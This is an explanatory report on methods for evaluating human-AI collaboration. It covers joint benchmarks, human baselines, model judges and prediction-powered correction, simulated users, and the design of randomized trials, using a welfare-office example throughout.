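*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows why an AI system's score when working alone can be a poor guide to how well a person and the system do together. The system adds little if it is right mainly on questions the person would already get right. Suppose caseworkers know the answers to 50 of 100 questions. Assistant A answers 85 correctly, including all 50 that the caseworkers know. Assistant B answers 75 correctly, but 45 of these are questions the caseworkers would miss. If caseworkers could always tell whose answer was right, they would score 85 with A and 95 with B.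 Real caseworkers can't always tell, so the office would have to test them working with each assistant.

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this difference. On seven work tasks, models either did the job themselves or wrote advice for a weaker model that did it. On five of the seven, the model that did the job best did not give the best advice. On three, the weaker model did better with no advice than with advice from any of the other models. The worker was a model, not a person, and model judges scored the results, so the size of the effect may be different for people.

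### What CentaurEval measured

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents a joint evaluation for programming, with 45 task templates that cover software development, machine learning and data science at three levels of difficulty. An AI agent fills in each template with details such as a company, a data size and function names, so one template yields many tasks.

The researchers recruited 45 people who regularly used AI coding tools. Each person did four tasks, two with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and two without. The tasks were in a balanced order and split over two sessions one day apart. Each task had a 60-minute limit and counted as solved only if the code passed every hidden test, including checks of speed and memory use. In the AI-alone condition, Copilot attempted 450 fixed tasks made from the same templates.

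| Condition | Solved | Share (95% interval) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, f(K, 0) | 3 of 450 | 0.67% (0.23 to 1.94) | 0.50 million |
| Person alone, f(0, L) | 17 of 90 | 18.89% (12.1 to 28.2) | 0 |
| Together, f(K, L) | 28 of 90 | 31.11% (22.5 to 41.3) | 2.20 million |

The counts can be calculated from the percentages and the number of attempts. The gain is 12.22 points for the person and 30.44 points for the AI.

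The intervals for people with and without Copilot overlap, but the same people worked under both conditions, so a paired test is more sensitive than comparing the intervals. Luo and colleagues report P = 0.007. A sign test would give that value if results were better with Copilot in 13 pairs, better without it in two, and tied in the rest. This is fairly good evidence of a real gain, but not of its exact size.

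The pairs used more than four times as many tokens as the AI alone, so the comparison does not keep K constant. The extra tokens probably explain little of the difference. Even with ten tries at each task, which would take about 5 million tokens, Copilot solved only 3.11%. When a researcher stepped in to fix purely technical failures, it solved 2.89% at the first try.

The scoring rule also affects how much time Copilot seems to save. People averaged 53 minutes without it and 47 with it, but every failure counted as 60 minutes, so part of the 6-minute saving comes from the difference in success rates. When Luo and colleagues break the times down by professional track, apparently without this penalty, the saving is only about 3 minutes.

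The logs record some of what each side contributed. In one case, the participant realized that the old code supplied with the task was a distraction and chose a different strategy, which the AI had not found on its own. Copilot then improved the strategy and wrote about 200 lines of code. In a questionnaire, 12 of the 15 best performers said the AI had suggested a fundamentally different approach, compared with 11 of the other 30. Luo and colleagues see this as a sign that coding assistants have become partners in reasoning. But the study did not assign participants to take such suggestions, and the best performers may have had more good ones to remember.

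### How the choice of tasks shapes the gains

Luo and colleagues kept a template only if Claude Sonnet 4 solved at most one of 20 tasks made from it, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved at most one of ten. Because Copilot ran on Claude Sonnet 4 in the main experiment, the AI's near-zero score was a condition for including a task, and the 30-point gain is almost equal to the joint score.

Screening of this kind can greatly exaggerate what people add. Suppose an AI system alone solves 70 of 100 ordinary tasks. When a person is involved, they solve 6 of the 30 tasks the system had failed, but the person overrules a right answer on 4 of the other 70, so success rises only from 70% to 72%. An evaluator who kept only the 30 failed tasks would see success rise from 0% to 20%, and would have removed every task on which the person could make the result worse.

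The 12-point gain for people is more informative, because the researchers did not screen out tasks that people could solve. Participants without AI solved 11 of the 30 easy tasks, although the researchers describe the tasks in their abstract as intractable for people working alone. Still, the researchers deliberately included tedious code and algorithms that courses rarely cover, so people may gain less from Copilot on ordinary programming work.

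Some of the difficulty was also artificial. One hard task is to sum customers' most frequent transaction values in a moving window, and Luo and colleagues made its full description wordy so that a model would struggle to parse it. A person who restates such a task in plain language helps, but so would a better-written task or a model that can follow long instructions.

The researchers acknowledge that the need for collaboration is "model-relative". They tested five models available in Copilot in July 2025, and no results with newer ones seem to have appeared. Newer models may well solve many of these tasks alone. Suppose one solves 40% alone and 50% with a person, while people alone still solve 19%. The person's gain from working together would rise to 31 points and the AI's would fall to 10, even though the new model is better both alone and as a helper. If the researchers then replaced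 the tasks it could solve alone, nobody could compare the new scores with the old ones.

Tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone help show where people still matter and which interface helps them most. But to learn how much people add to a job, an evaluator should sample the job's tasks without first checking whether the AI fails them. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this, using 322 real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, though it selected simple, well-defined ones. An AI agent tried each job, and experienced freelancers graded the result and explained what was wrong. The agent then retried many of the jobs it had failed. Completion rose from 39.8% to 51.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 19.6% to 33.5% for GPT-5.

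But the retry used more computing time as well as human time. Yi and colleagues did not report a second try without feedback, so an unknown part of the 11 to 14 points may come from trying twice.

They also give a formula for when a person's help is worth paying for. If a method succeeds with probability s, costs c, and success is worth V, its expected value is sV − c. Joint work beats the AI alone when

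V > (c_joint − c_AI) / (s_joint − s_AI).

If the feedback and retry cost an extra $5 for Claude Sonnet 4, the threshold is 5 / 0.114, or about $44. The formula assumes that a failure costs nothing beyond the work. When a failure does damage, as a wrong benefits form can, V includes the cost of that damage, so human help pays off for smaller jobs too.

### What a sound human baseline requires

The value f(0, L) is a human baseline, and measuring it carelessly distorts the gain for the person. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, how they performed, and any differences between their test and the AI's. It asks developers without a human baseline to explain why, and to offer and justify another reference point, such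 as expert judgment.

In CentaurEval, people received freshly generated tasks, while the AI worked on a fixed set. CentaurEval discloses this difference, which probably matters little because two experts checked the generated tasks for consistent difficulty. The ban on reference material in the caseworker study mattered more. In a sound baseline, people also have enough time, familiar tools and a reason to try hard.

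*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, is an example of a careful human baseline. The researchers recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks, and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before starting. At least two people attempted each task, with the same computing and time limits as the AI. They used the same AI model to write the code, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. They therefore worked without AI only on the skill being tested, and a good scientist who programs slowly was not at a disadvantage.

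*TasteVal* uses the best human attempt on each task as its baseline. This suits a claim that a model beats the best available expert, but it makes the baseline depend on how many experts took part. If experts' scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the best of two will average about 56 and the best of five about 62. A developer could make its model look better by recruiting fewer experts. STREAM calls for a justification when the human figure is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's. Reporting both the average and the best attempt would let readers make either comparison.

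### Scoring the interaction as well as the result

Xuan and colleagues found that most interactive tests record the whole interaction but mainly score whether the task succeeded. Few measure recovery from mistakes. The researchers propose several rules for designing such tests.

An evaluator should first state which parts of the record count as evidence, and for what claim. They should also fix the protocol: how a session starts, what each side may do and see, what ends the session, and whether the assistant remembers earlier ones. Even a small change to the protocol can alter the result. For example, an applicant who may restart the chat can abandon a confused conversation that would otherwise have ended in failure.

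Xuan and colleagues also want tests to include deliberate problems, such as ambiguous requests, misleading feedback or a tool that fails. The office could give its fictional household a payslip that shows take-home pay more prominently than pay before tax, then see whether the applicant or the assistant notices if the wrong figure is used.

Finally, they advise reporting the outcome, the process and the risks separately. Suppose 100 applicants use each of two assistants:

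| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who make a mistake | 25 | 50 |
| Mistakes corrected before submission | 5 | 30 |
| Correct forms | 80 | 80 |

The outcomes are equal, but applicants corrected 20% of their mistakes with A and 60% with B. If a new form caused 60 applicants in each group to make a mistake and these rates stayed the same, A's group would hand in 52 correct forms and B's group 76. Risk also needs a separate measure, because B might get its higher correction rate by asking applicants for bank statements that the office doesn't need.

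*From Tasks to Turns* (2026) suggests how much a final score can leave out. It compares pairs of checkpoints in archived and simulated work sessions by the quality of the final result and the number of tokens still needed to reach it. Quality was identical in 2,320 of 2,537 comparisons, but the number of tokens often differed within these ties. On one set of code-repair tasks, it differed by more than 20% in about 83% of the ties.

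*From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026) also scores sessions by quality and cost. Its data include 112 travel-planning sessions and 42 in which people analyzed a dataset and submitted a chart. After the chart task, participants also rated how useful the AI was and how productive the interaction felt. Such ratings are worth collecting, but they can't replace measuring time, since the developers METR studied felt faster while working more slowly.

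A process score creates new ways to cheat. If the office rewarded short conversations, a developer could make the assistant stop asking questions, including the one about pay before tax. Xuan and colleagues recommend testing in unfamiliar environments and looking closely at suspiciously efficient sessions.

### A three-tier scheme

No office can run a full joint evaluation on every assistant. In *Position*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) propose three tiers of evaluation. The first uses standalone benchmarks for basic screening. The second replaces human teams with substitutes, such as simulated users, which allow quick changes to the design. The third tests real participants, either when a system is close to deployment or to establish how well teams perform in a new field.

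As with the earlier screening, the first two tiers should remove only clearly poor systems. If the office kept only the top scorer on its 200 questions, it would choose assistant A in the earlier example and never learn that caseworkers could do better with B. The CentaurBench results also support this approach.

For a first test with real participants, Kulveit and colleagues suggest using real problems from open-source software projects and comparing four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, the two working at the same time, and the two taking turns. Researchers would measure how many problems each group solves, how long that takes, and whether reviewers accept the code. They would also record how often people accept or reject AI suggestions, and how often they are right to do so. Participants would solve a separate set of problems without AI before and after the session, to show whether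 they had learned anything. Few joint evaluations measure learning, but it matters to an employer whose staff may someday have to work without the system.

### Objections to joint evaluation

Kulveit and colleagues accept that tests with people are slower and more expensive, but say researchers can share platforms, hire crowd workers and reserve real participants for the last tier. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also suggests competitions and experiments inside products that people already use.

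Cost is a weak objection to testing whether an assistant helps a lot, but a strong one to ranking every new model on a leaderboard, because smaller differences take more attempts to detect. Repeating CentaurEval's joint condition with a new model would take 90 attempts, or at most about 70 hours of participants' time. At $50 an hour, the rate in METR's second developer trial, that is $3,500 plus staff and computing. But with 90 attempts per model, two models would have to differ by about 14 points to be statistically distinguishable. Detecting a 5-point difference four times in five would take roughly 1,300 attempts and more than $50,000 in participants' pay per model.

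Competitions reduce the cost by giving up control. The *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a contest in which 29 teams worked on data-science problems for ten days with any AI tools they liked. The organizers later scored AI systems working alone in the same way. More than 400 people had registered, but only 80 were on teams that submitted working entries, and those 80 were probably keener and more skilled than the rest. Because every team could use AI, the contest didn't measure f(0, L). K and L also differed from team to team because budgets weren't fixed.

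Another objection is that the results depend on who takes part. Kulveit and colleagues answer that researchers can test the same people under several conditions, use large enough samples and describe participants clearly. These steps deal with random variation, but they don't make the results apply to other people. Suppose practiced AI users gain 20 points from an assistant and newcomers gain 4. The average gain will be about 17 points in a sample with 80% practiced users and about 7 in one with 20%. For CentaurEval, Luo and colleagues recruited only East Asian students and recent graduates who already used coding assistants, so no statistical adjustment can show how newcomers would do on it. Kulveit and colleagues call skill at working with AI a particularly important factor to measure, and reporting results separately by skill would answer most of this objection.

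AI evaluators could use the methods that researchers in human–computer interaction have developed over decades of studying people using software. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the established measures of trust or mental effort need questionnaires, trained observers or people thinking aloud, which don't scale to a leaderboard with hundreds of remote and often anonymous entries. That is a good reason to look for signals in the logs that are easier to collect, but it doesn't justify dropping the established measures in the meantime. Luo and colleagues gave all 45 participants a questionnaire on effort, confidence and trust without apparent difficulty. Kulveit and colleagues also say that someone has to check any new signal against the old measures before a leaderboard can rely on it.

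The last objection is that joint evaluation will matter less as AI systems do more work alone. Kulveit and colleagues would keep standalone tests, and they answer the objection with the example of self-driving cars. A car must be safe without help, but people still monitor fleets, set policy and sometimes take over. This reply holds for supervised systems, although the test has to measure different things, such as how many errors supervisors catch and whether they stay attentive through a long shift. If nobody supervises or uses the system during the task, L is zero and an automated test of f(K, 0) is enough. But an office can't know in advance that people add nothing, so it needs at least one joint test before it removes them.

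Both position papers also express the hope that joint evaluation will lead companies to build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. This is their least certain claim. Although developers improve what they measure, tasks that AI can't yet do alone are also an attractive target for automation. Luo and colleagues, for example, hope that CentaurEval will help researchers develop "truly autonomous coding agents".

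## Model judges and simulated users in place of people

Even one joint test takes weeks of recruiting, and caseworkers can't handle cases while they grade replies. AI models can do both jobs. A model judge scores outputs in place of a rater, and a simulated user plays the applicant in place of a participant. The office could then grade 10,000 replies overnight, or hold 500 practice conversations with every new version of the assistant. But the results would depend on another AI model, and someone has to measure that model's errors.

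### How a model judge works

An evaluator gives the judge the applicant's question, the assistant's reply, the grading instructions and often a reference such as the policy manual, then asks for a grade. The prompt may also include a few graded examples or tell the judge to reason step by step. Some evaluators run several prompts and take the majority grade. The specification should include all of these choices and the exact version of the judge.

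A model judge's errors tend to go in the same direction, so grading more replies doesn't average them out. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that model judges produce uniform judgments and avoid extreme categories. If a judge gives a 2 to a reply that deserves a 1, and a 4 to one that deserves a 5, it halves the gap between them. A judge that compares two replies may also favor the one it sees first, the longer one, or one written by a related model. The office can check for order bias by submitting every pair in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes.

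To find other biases, the office has to compare the judge's grades with people's. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns against showing people the judge's grade and asking them to correct it, because they tend to agree with it even when it is wrong. Using those corrections as examples in the judge's prompt would then reinforce the judge's own mistakes. Caseworkers should therefore grade the replies before they see the judge's grades. Even then, people often change their criteria as they see more replies, especially if they have to give a long reply a single score.

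The same article proposes that experts list the facts a good reply must contain and let the model judge look for them. For a question about medical deductions, a caseworker might write "travel to appointments counts". This uses people's expertise where it is most reliable, but checking replies against the list won't catch a mistake nobody expected, such as an invented deadline.

### When a judge can stand in for a rater

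Suppose the judge agrees with the majority of caseworkers on 80% of replies. That figure alone doesn't show whether the judge is good enough, because individual caseworkers also disagree with the majority, perhaps just as often. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the judge with each rater in turn. Their test needs at least three raters and about 50 to 100 items:

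1. Set one rater aside. On each item, compare how well the judge and that rater match the remaining raters.
2. Calculate p_judge, the share of items on which the judge matches them at least as well as the rater does, and p_rater, the share on which the rater matches them at least as well as the judge does. Ties count toward both.
3. Test whether p_judge is significantly greater than p_rater − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
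4. Do the same for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that, on 100 replies, the judge beats the first caseworker on 10, does worse on 15, and ties on 75. Then p_judge is 0.85 and p_rater is 0.90. The difference of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.05. With ε at 0.2, the test statistic is (0.05 − 0.2) / 0.05 = −3, a clear win for the judge, but with ε at 0.1 it is −1, which is not significant.

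So a judge can win against a caseworker who is somewhat better than it is. Calderon and colleagues used an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts, because expert time costs the most. A larger ε for experts makes sense for labeling a large dataset cheaply, but it is more questionable when the office chose experts because mistakes are serious. In that case, the office should use a smaller ε and collect more ratings.

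On nine of the ten datasets, at least one judge passed with some form of prompt. The result also depended on the quality being judged. For pictures of skin lesions, every judge tested passed on color but did poorly on shape. An office that wants to automate grades for both accuracy and clarity should therefore test the judge separately on each.

The test needs the same raters to label all the items, which many projects can't arrange. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement. They repeatedly draw three human ratings for each item, replace one with the judge's, and compare Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if they can be confident, at the usual 5% level, that

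loss of agreement < 0.1 × (1 − human agreement).

If people's agreement is 0.60, the judge may lower it by up to 0.04.

They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). The number rises to 95 (47%) if each judge uses its best prompt, but that figure is somewhat inflated because the same items were used to choose the prompt and to decide whether the judge passed. Results varied widely by task. Every judge passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set about persuasion, where replacing one human rating with Gemini 3.1 Pro's cut agreement from 0.31 to 0.06.

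One of the datasets, a collection of small photographs, has known correct answers, so passing can be compared with accuracy. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

A pass means little when people hardly agree with each other. If their agreement is 0.05, the allowed loss is 0.095, which is larger than the agreement itself. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. A judge can also pass by matching the larger of two groups with different views. If the office wants to know whether a judge's ratings of clarity match those of former applicants, it should run the test on former applicants' ratings alone.

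### Correcting the judge's average

A judge that fails these tests can still be useful if the office only needs an average, because it can measure the judge's bias and remove it. The method is called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

estimate = judge's mean over all items + mean of (human − judge) over the items that both have labeled.

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 replies. Caseworkers grade a random 400 of these, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and pass 72%, while the judge passes 80% of the same 400. The estimate is

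80% + (72% − 80%) = 72%.

The caseworkers' grades alone would have given the same answer here, because the 400 replies happened to be typical. If the office had drawn an easier sample, on which caseworkers passed 75% and the judge passed 83%, the caseworkers' grades alone would have given 75%. The corrected estimate would still be 80% + (75% − 83%) = 72%, because it subtracts the 3 percentage points by which the judge's pass rate on the sample exceeded its overall rate.

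The uncertainty has two parts. With N items for the judge and n shared items, the standard error is approximately

√(variance of the judge's grades / N + variance of (human − judge) / n).

In the example, the judge's part is only √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000), or 0.4 points. The other part depends on how often the judge and the caseworkers disagree about individual replies, which can vary widely for the same 8-point gap in the averages. Suppose that, out of all replies, one judge passes 10% that caseworkers would fail and fails 2% that they would pass, while another judge does so for 18% and 10%. Both overstate the pass rate by 8 points, but the first disagrees with the caseworkers on 12% of replies and the second on 28%.

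| Standard error | Judge that disagrees on 12% | Judge that disagrees on 28% |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' 400 grades alone | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Simple correction | 1.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Tuned correction | 1.7 points | 2.2 points |

With the better judge, 400 human grades are worth about 670. With the worse one, the simple correction is less precise than ignoring the judge. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, give a more general formula that avoids this:

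estimate = human mean − λ × (judge's mean on the shared items − judge's mean over all items).

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. Evaluators choose the λ that makes the estimate most precise, which is about 0.75 for the better judge and 0.26 for the worse one. Having the better judge grade 100,000 replies instead of 10,000 would lower the standard error of the simple correction only from 1.73 to 1.69 points. More human grades, or a judge that agrees with people more often, would reduce it much more.

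The method assumes that the 400 replies are a random sample of the kind of replies in the 10,000, and that nobody used them to develop the judge. If the office instead sends caseworkers the replies that look most doubtful, it needs a version of the method that accounts for how it chose them. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying the method to AI evaluation assumes the choice of what people grade does not depend on earlier results, though recent extensions relax this. The correction also can't fix mistakes in the human grades, because it estimates how these caseworkers would have graded all 10,000 replies.

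To compare two assistants, people and the model judge must both rate a sample of each assistant's replies. Suppose the judge passes 80% of A's replies and 78% of B's, but overstates A's pass rate by 8 points and B's by 2, perhaps because A writes more fluently. The corrected rates are 72% for A and 76% for B, so B is better. Applying A's correction to both would have left A ahead. Even an accurate judge can cause this kind of error. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which model labels were 90% accurate, yet the 95% intervals calculated from them contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

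The same idea works for more complicated scores. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to search results, where people label individual documents but the score applies to a whole query. The paper tests the method on a public benchmark and in a live product.

### How a simulated user takes part in a test

Unlike a model judge, which reads a finished reply, a simulated user produces half of the conversation. τ-bench, the customer-service test mentioned earlier, has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The simulated user follows a written brief, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle under certain conditions, and talks to the agent under test. The agent can look up and change records in a database but must follow the company's policies. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the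 database is in the one expected state and whether the agent gave all the information the task required.

A simulated user makes an interactive test as easy to rerun as a set of questions, although the conversation differs each time. The score then depends on the simulated user as well as the agent. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A specification that names only the agent therefore omits a choice that changed the success rate by up to 9 percentage points in this study.

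### Realistic scenarios and realistic people

Hullman and colleagues examine when simulated people can count as evidence about real ones. Researchers often show that the two match in one setting and then rely on simulation in similar settings. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation and argue that it can't rule out systematic bias. In one comparison they cite, of 156 psychology and management experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A model with both rates would produce a significant result about equally often whether or not people had shown an effect.

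The alternative is statistical calibration, which includes the prediction-powered method, here using simulated answers instead of the judge's grades. The gains so far have been modest. In a study of moral dilemmas, combining 100,000 simulated decisions with 10,000 human ones was at most as precise as using 11,275 human decisions alone. People's choices are hard to predict, but caseworkers applying the same manual agree much more often. The method may therefore save more human work when a model grades replies than when it plays an applicant.

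A test with simulated users can also be realistic in one respect and not in another. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), for example, has 397 tasks in six fields, including airline service, coding, research and bargaining. The simulated person can answer questions, comment on drafts, and approve or stop actions, and the evaluator sets how much of this the person does. With GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the simulated person, equal partnership raised success compared with the agent alone, from 39% to 52% on coding tasks and from 13% to 67% on research tasks.

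Four human reviewers checked 79 of the benchmark's scenarios, with three reviews for each. They asked whether the scenario was plausible, whether its parts fitted together, and whether the scoring covered what mattered, and they passed 91% of the scenarios. Wu and colleagues state explicitly that this validates the scenarios, and that whether the simulated people behave like real ones is a separate question. For example, a reviewer can confirm that travelers ask to move a booking to the cheapest flight the next day without knowing whether GPT-4.1 asks the way a traveler would.

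They also varied the model that simulated the person on 60 tasks, keeping GPT-4.1 as the agent. The agent solved 15% of these tasks alone. It solved more with each of the four models that played the partner, but the share ranged from 27% to 40%. All four might also share a fault, such as being more patient than people, which swapping one for another wouldn't reveal.

An agent's success rate can depend heavily on how the simulated person behaves. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 play people with different personalities in the same tasks. In bargaining, the agent's success rate differed by 63 percentage points between the best and worst of three personalities, compared with less than 7 points in the three customer-service fields. Without knowing how real negotiators behave, we can't tell which bargaining result to expect in practice.

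As with CentaurEval, the choice of tasks probably inflates the gain, because the review process was meant to exclude scenarios that an agent could complete identically without a person, given the same information, tools and permissions.

### Simulated customers compared with real ones

Two studies from 2026 put real people in τ-bench's customer role. The larger one, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), recruited 451 people through the crowd-work site Prolific. Three separate groups covered all 165 tasks, playing the customer described in the brief and talking to the same agent, GPT-5.2. Then 31 models played the same role.

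The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The second figure is the highest of 31, so part of the 14-point gap may be luck, but the agent did better with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It did worse with models built specially to imitate users, which the researchers attribute to those models' trouble following complicated briefs.

The conversations suggest why simulated customers are easier to serve. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. A simulated customer often opens with a name, an email address and an order number, while a person might just ask for help with a return. The agent gets less practice at finding out what is missing, a skill it would need to help an applicant with a vague question about income.

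But a simulator can sound unlike people and still predict outcomes fairly well. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers at each difficulty level. Of the 16 simulators they compared in detail, GPT-4o came closest, with an average difference of 9.6 points, although its style was among the least human. The groups of people differed from one another by 8.1 points on the same measure. An evaluator who chose a simulator because its messages looked natural could therefore get worse predictions.

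Changing the prompt does not easily fix the problem. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, some features of its messages became more human. But on the 50 tasks they tried, its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its predictions of success got worse.

Replacing people also removes their opinion of the service. GPT-5.1 read the human customers' conversations and answered the same rating questions they had, each with three to five options. It rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than the customers did, and willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher. τ-bench's scoring program did not match customers' views either. Customers considered the task successful in 71% of the conversations that the program marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. The program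 may have been right in some of that 71%, since a customer can be happy with a refund that the company's policy forbids.

To study differences between customers, Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did four of 18 shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, so that its average success rate with simulated customers on these tasks was 50%.

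| US participants | Success rate | Average gap from simulation across difficulty levels |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

For speakers of Standard American English, the agent's overall success rate almost exactly matched the simulated rate, but only because errors at different levels canceled out. Among all US participants, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, and only 39% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of five simulated runs.

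Some of this mismatch comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row, so some tasks in the hardest group were probably easier than they looked. The sorting can't explain the difference between the two groups of speakers, who did tasks from the same pool. That difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A welfare office that tested its assistant only on simulated applicants could easily miss a gap like this.

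### Which uses each check supports

| Check | Use it supports |
|---|---|
| People review the scenarios | Finding faults in an agent, and comparing its versions under fixed conditions |
| Evaluators swap the simulator for other models | Claiming that a result does not depend on one simulator |
| Evaluators compare simulated and real users' behavior | Testing how an agent copes with that behavior, such as vague requests or impatience |
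| Evaluators compare success rates with simulated and real users | Predicting success for similar people, tasks and agents |

Once caseworkers had reviewed the scenarios, the office could use simulated applicants to check whether a new version of the assistant fails to ask about pay before tax. A failure in a plausible scenario is worth fixing even if the office doesn't know how often it would happen with real applicants. But the office couldn't use the simulated success rate to tell the county how many more applicants will hand in correct forms. Kulveit and colleagues, whose last tier uses real participants, point out that current models probably underrepresent the fatigue, emotion and variety of real users.

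Simulated users may or may not be reliable for choosing between two agents. A simulator that adds 14 points to every agent's score would still rank them correctly, but one that gives all the facts without being asked would favor an agent that is bad at asking for them. The human part of Zhou and colleagues' study used a single agent, so it can't show which of these happens. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each field, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

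## Planning and reporting a trial with participants

The office should decide how to collect and analyze the results before the first person arrives, because each real applicant gives only one useful result, while a simulated applicant can fill in the form as often as the office likes. If the office decides afterward, it can easily make choices that favor the assistant, even without meaning to.

### What to fix before the first participant

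For the trial that gives some applicants the assistant and others the usual help, the office's plan could look like this:

| Decision | The office's choice |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults in the county applying for food benefits for the first time |
| AI access | One labeled version of the assistant, with the county's policy manual |
| Comparison | The same online form, a printed guide and a telephone line |
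| Unit of randomization | The household |
| Primary outcome | A form with every required field correct within 14 days |
| Analysis | Difference between the groups' shares, with a 95% interval |
| Dropouts | Anyone who hands in no form counts as unsuccessful |
| AI use in the comparison group | The office asks about it afterward, but nobody changes groups |

A trial needs to define its population in terms that another team can apply. For the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues accepted only people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques, a limit that is far more useful to another team than the word "novice".

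The plan should specify a model version or how the trial will handle new releases. Active Site let participants use new models as they appeared, so its result can't be attributed to any one model.

The office randomizes households because two applicants at the same kitchen table will share what the assistant told them. If applicants also talk in the waiting room, it may have to assign whole days. People who come on the same day tend to have similar results, perhaps because the same clerk is on duty, so each adds less information. The required number of people then grows by

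design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of applicants per day and ρ is the correlation between the results of two people from the same day. With 20 applicants a day and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. A trial that needed 385 people in each group would now need 751.

Excluding people who drop out can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose the assistant makes no difference, and 50 of 100 applicants in each group would hand in a correct form. In the comparison group, 20 of the 50 who would have failed drop out first. If the office excludes them, that group's success rate becomes 50 of 80, or 62.5%, and the assistant seems to do harm. Counting them as unsuccessful keeps both groups at 50%. Active Site had a similar rule for the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions. The rule suits an outcome that people either reach or don't, but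 not a test score, because someone whose score is missing wouldn't necessarily have scored zero.

Applicants in the comparison group who use a public chatbot stay in that group for the main analysis. The office can add a second estimate by dividing the difference in the groups' average outcomes by the difference in their shares of AI users. This estimate should not be the main result because it assumes that the public chatbot helps as much as the office's assistant.

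Researchers sometimes have to depart from a trial's registered plan. Hong and colleagues had registered a statistical test that works badly with few successes, and they replaced it with an exact test. They also lowered the threshold for success in virus production after the trial, because participants had received too little material to reach the original one. They made both changes before anyone analyzing the data knew who had been in which group, so they couldn't have chosen them to favor the models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators of automated tests to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. The same record would also be useful in a trial.

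### The framework of 33 guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a framework from May 2026, turns decisions like these into 33 guidelines under five principles. Four of the principles are construct validity, internal validity, external validity and statistical conclusion validity, which is whether the data are strong enough for the claim. The fifth covers transparency, repeatability and verification. Strength in one principle can't make up for weakness in another. For example, the office could prove that the assistant makes applicants type faster and still not know whether their forms are correct.

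Several of the guidelines would change the office's plan. Under one, both groups use the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the comparison group. If the assistant is built into a redesigned form with clearer labels, applicants may do better because of the labels. The comparison group should then get the new form too, unless the office is deciding whether to buy the form and assistant together.

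Under another guideline, researchers should measure people's skill and experience with AI before assigning them to groups. In trials with fewer than 500 people, they should then randomize within small blocks of people with similar skill and experience. With blocks of four, for example, two of every four practiced AI users get the assistant. Measuring experience afterward would be unreliable because an hour with the assistant may change how people rate themselves.

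Even with these measurements, a trial needs many participants to show who benefits. By the framework's rule of thumb, testing whether an effect differs between two kinds of people takes about four times as many participants as testing for the effect itself. For the office, that would mean more than 1,500 people in each group. If a trial of that size isn't feasible, the office should say in advance that its results for newcomers and practiced users are exploratory.

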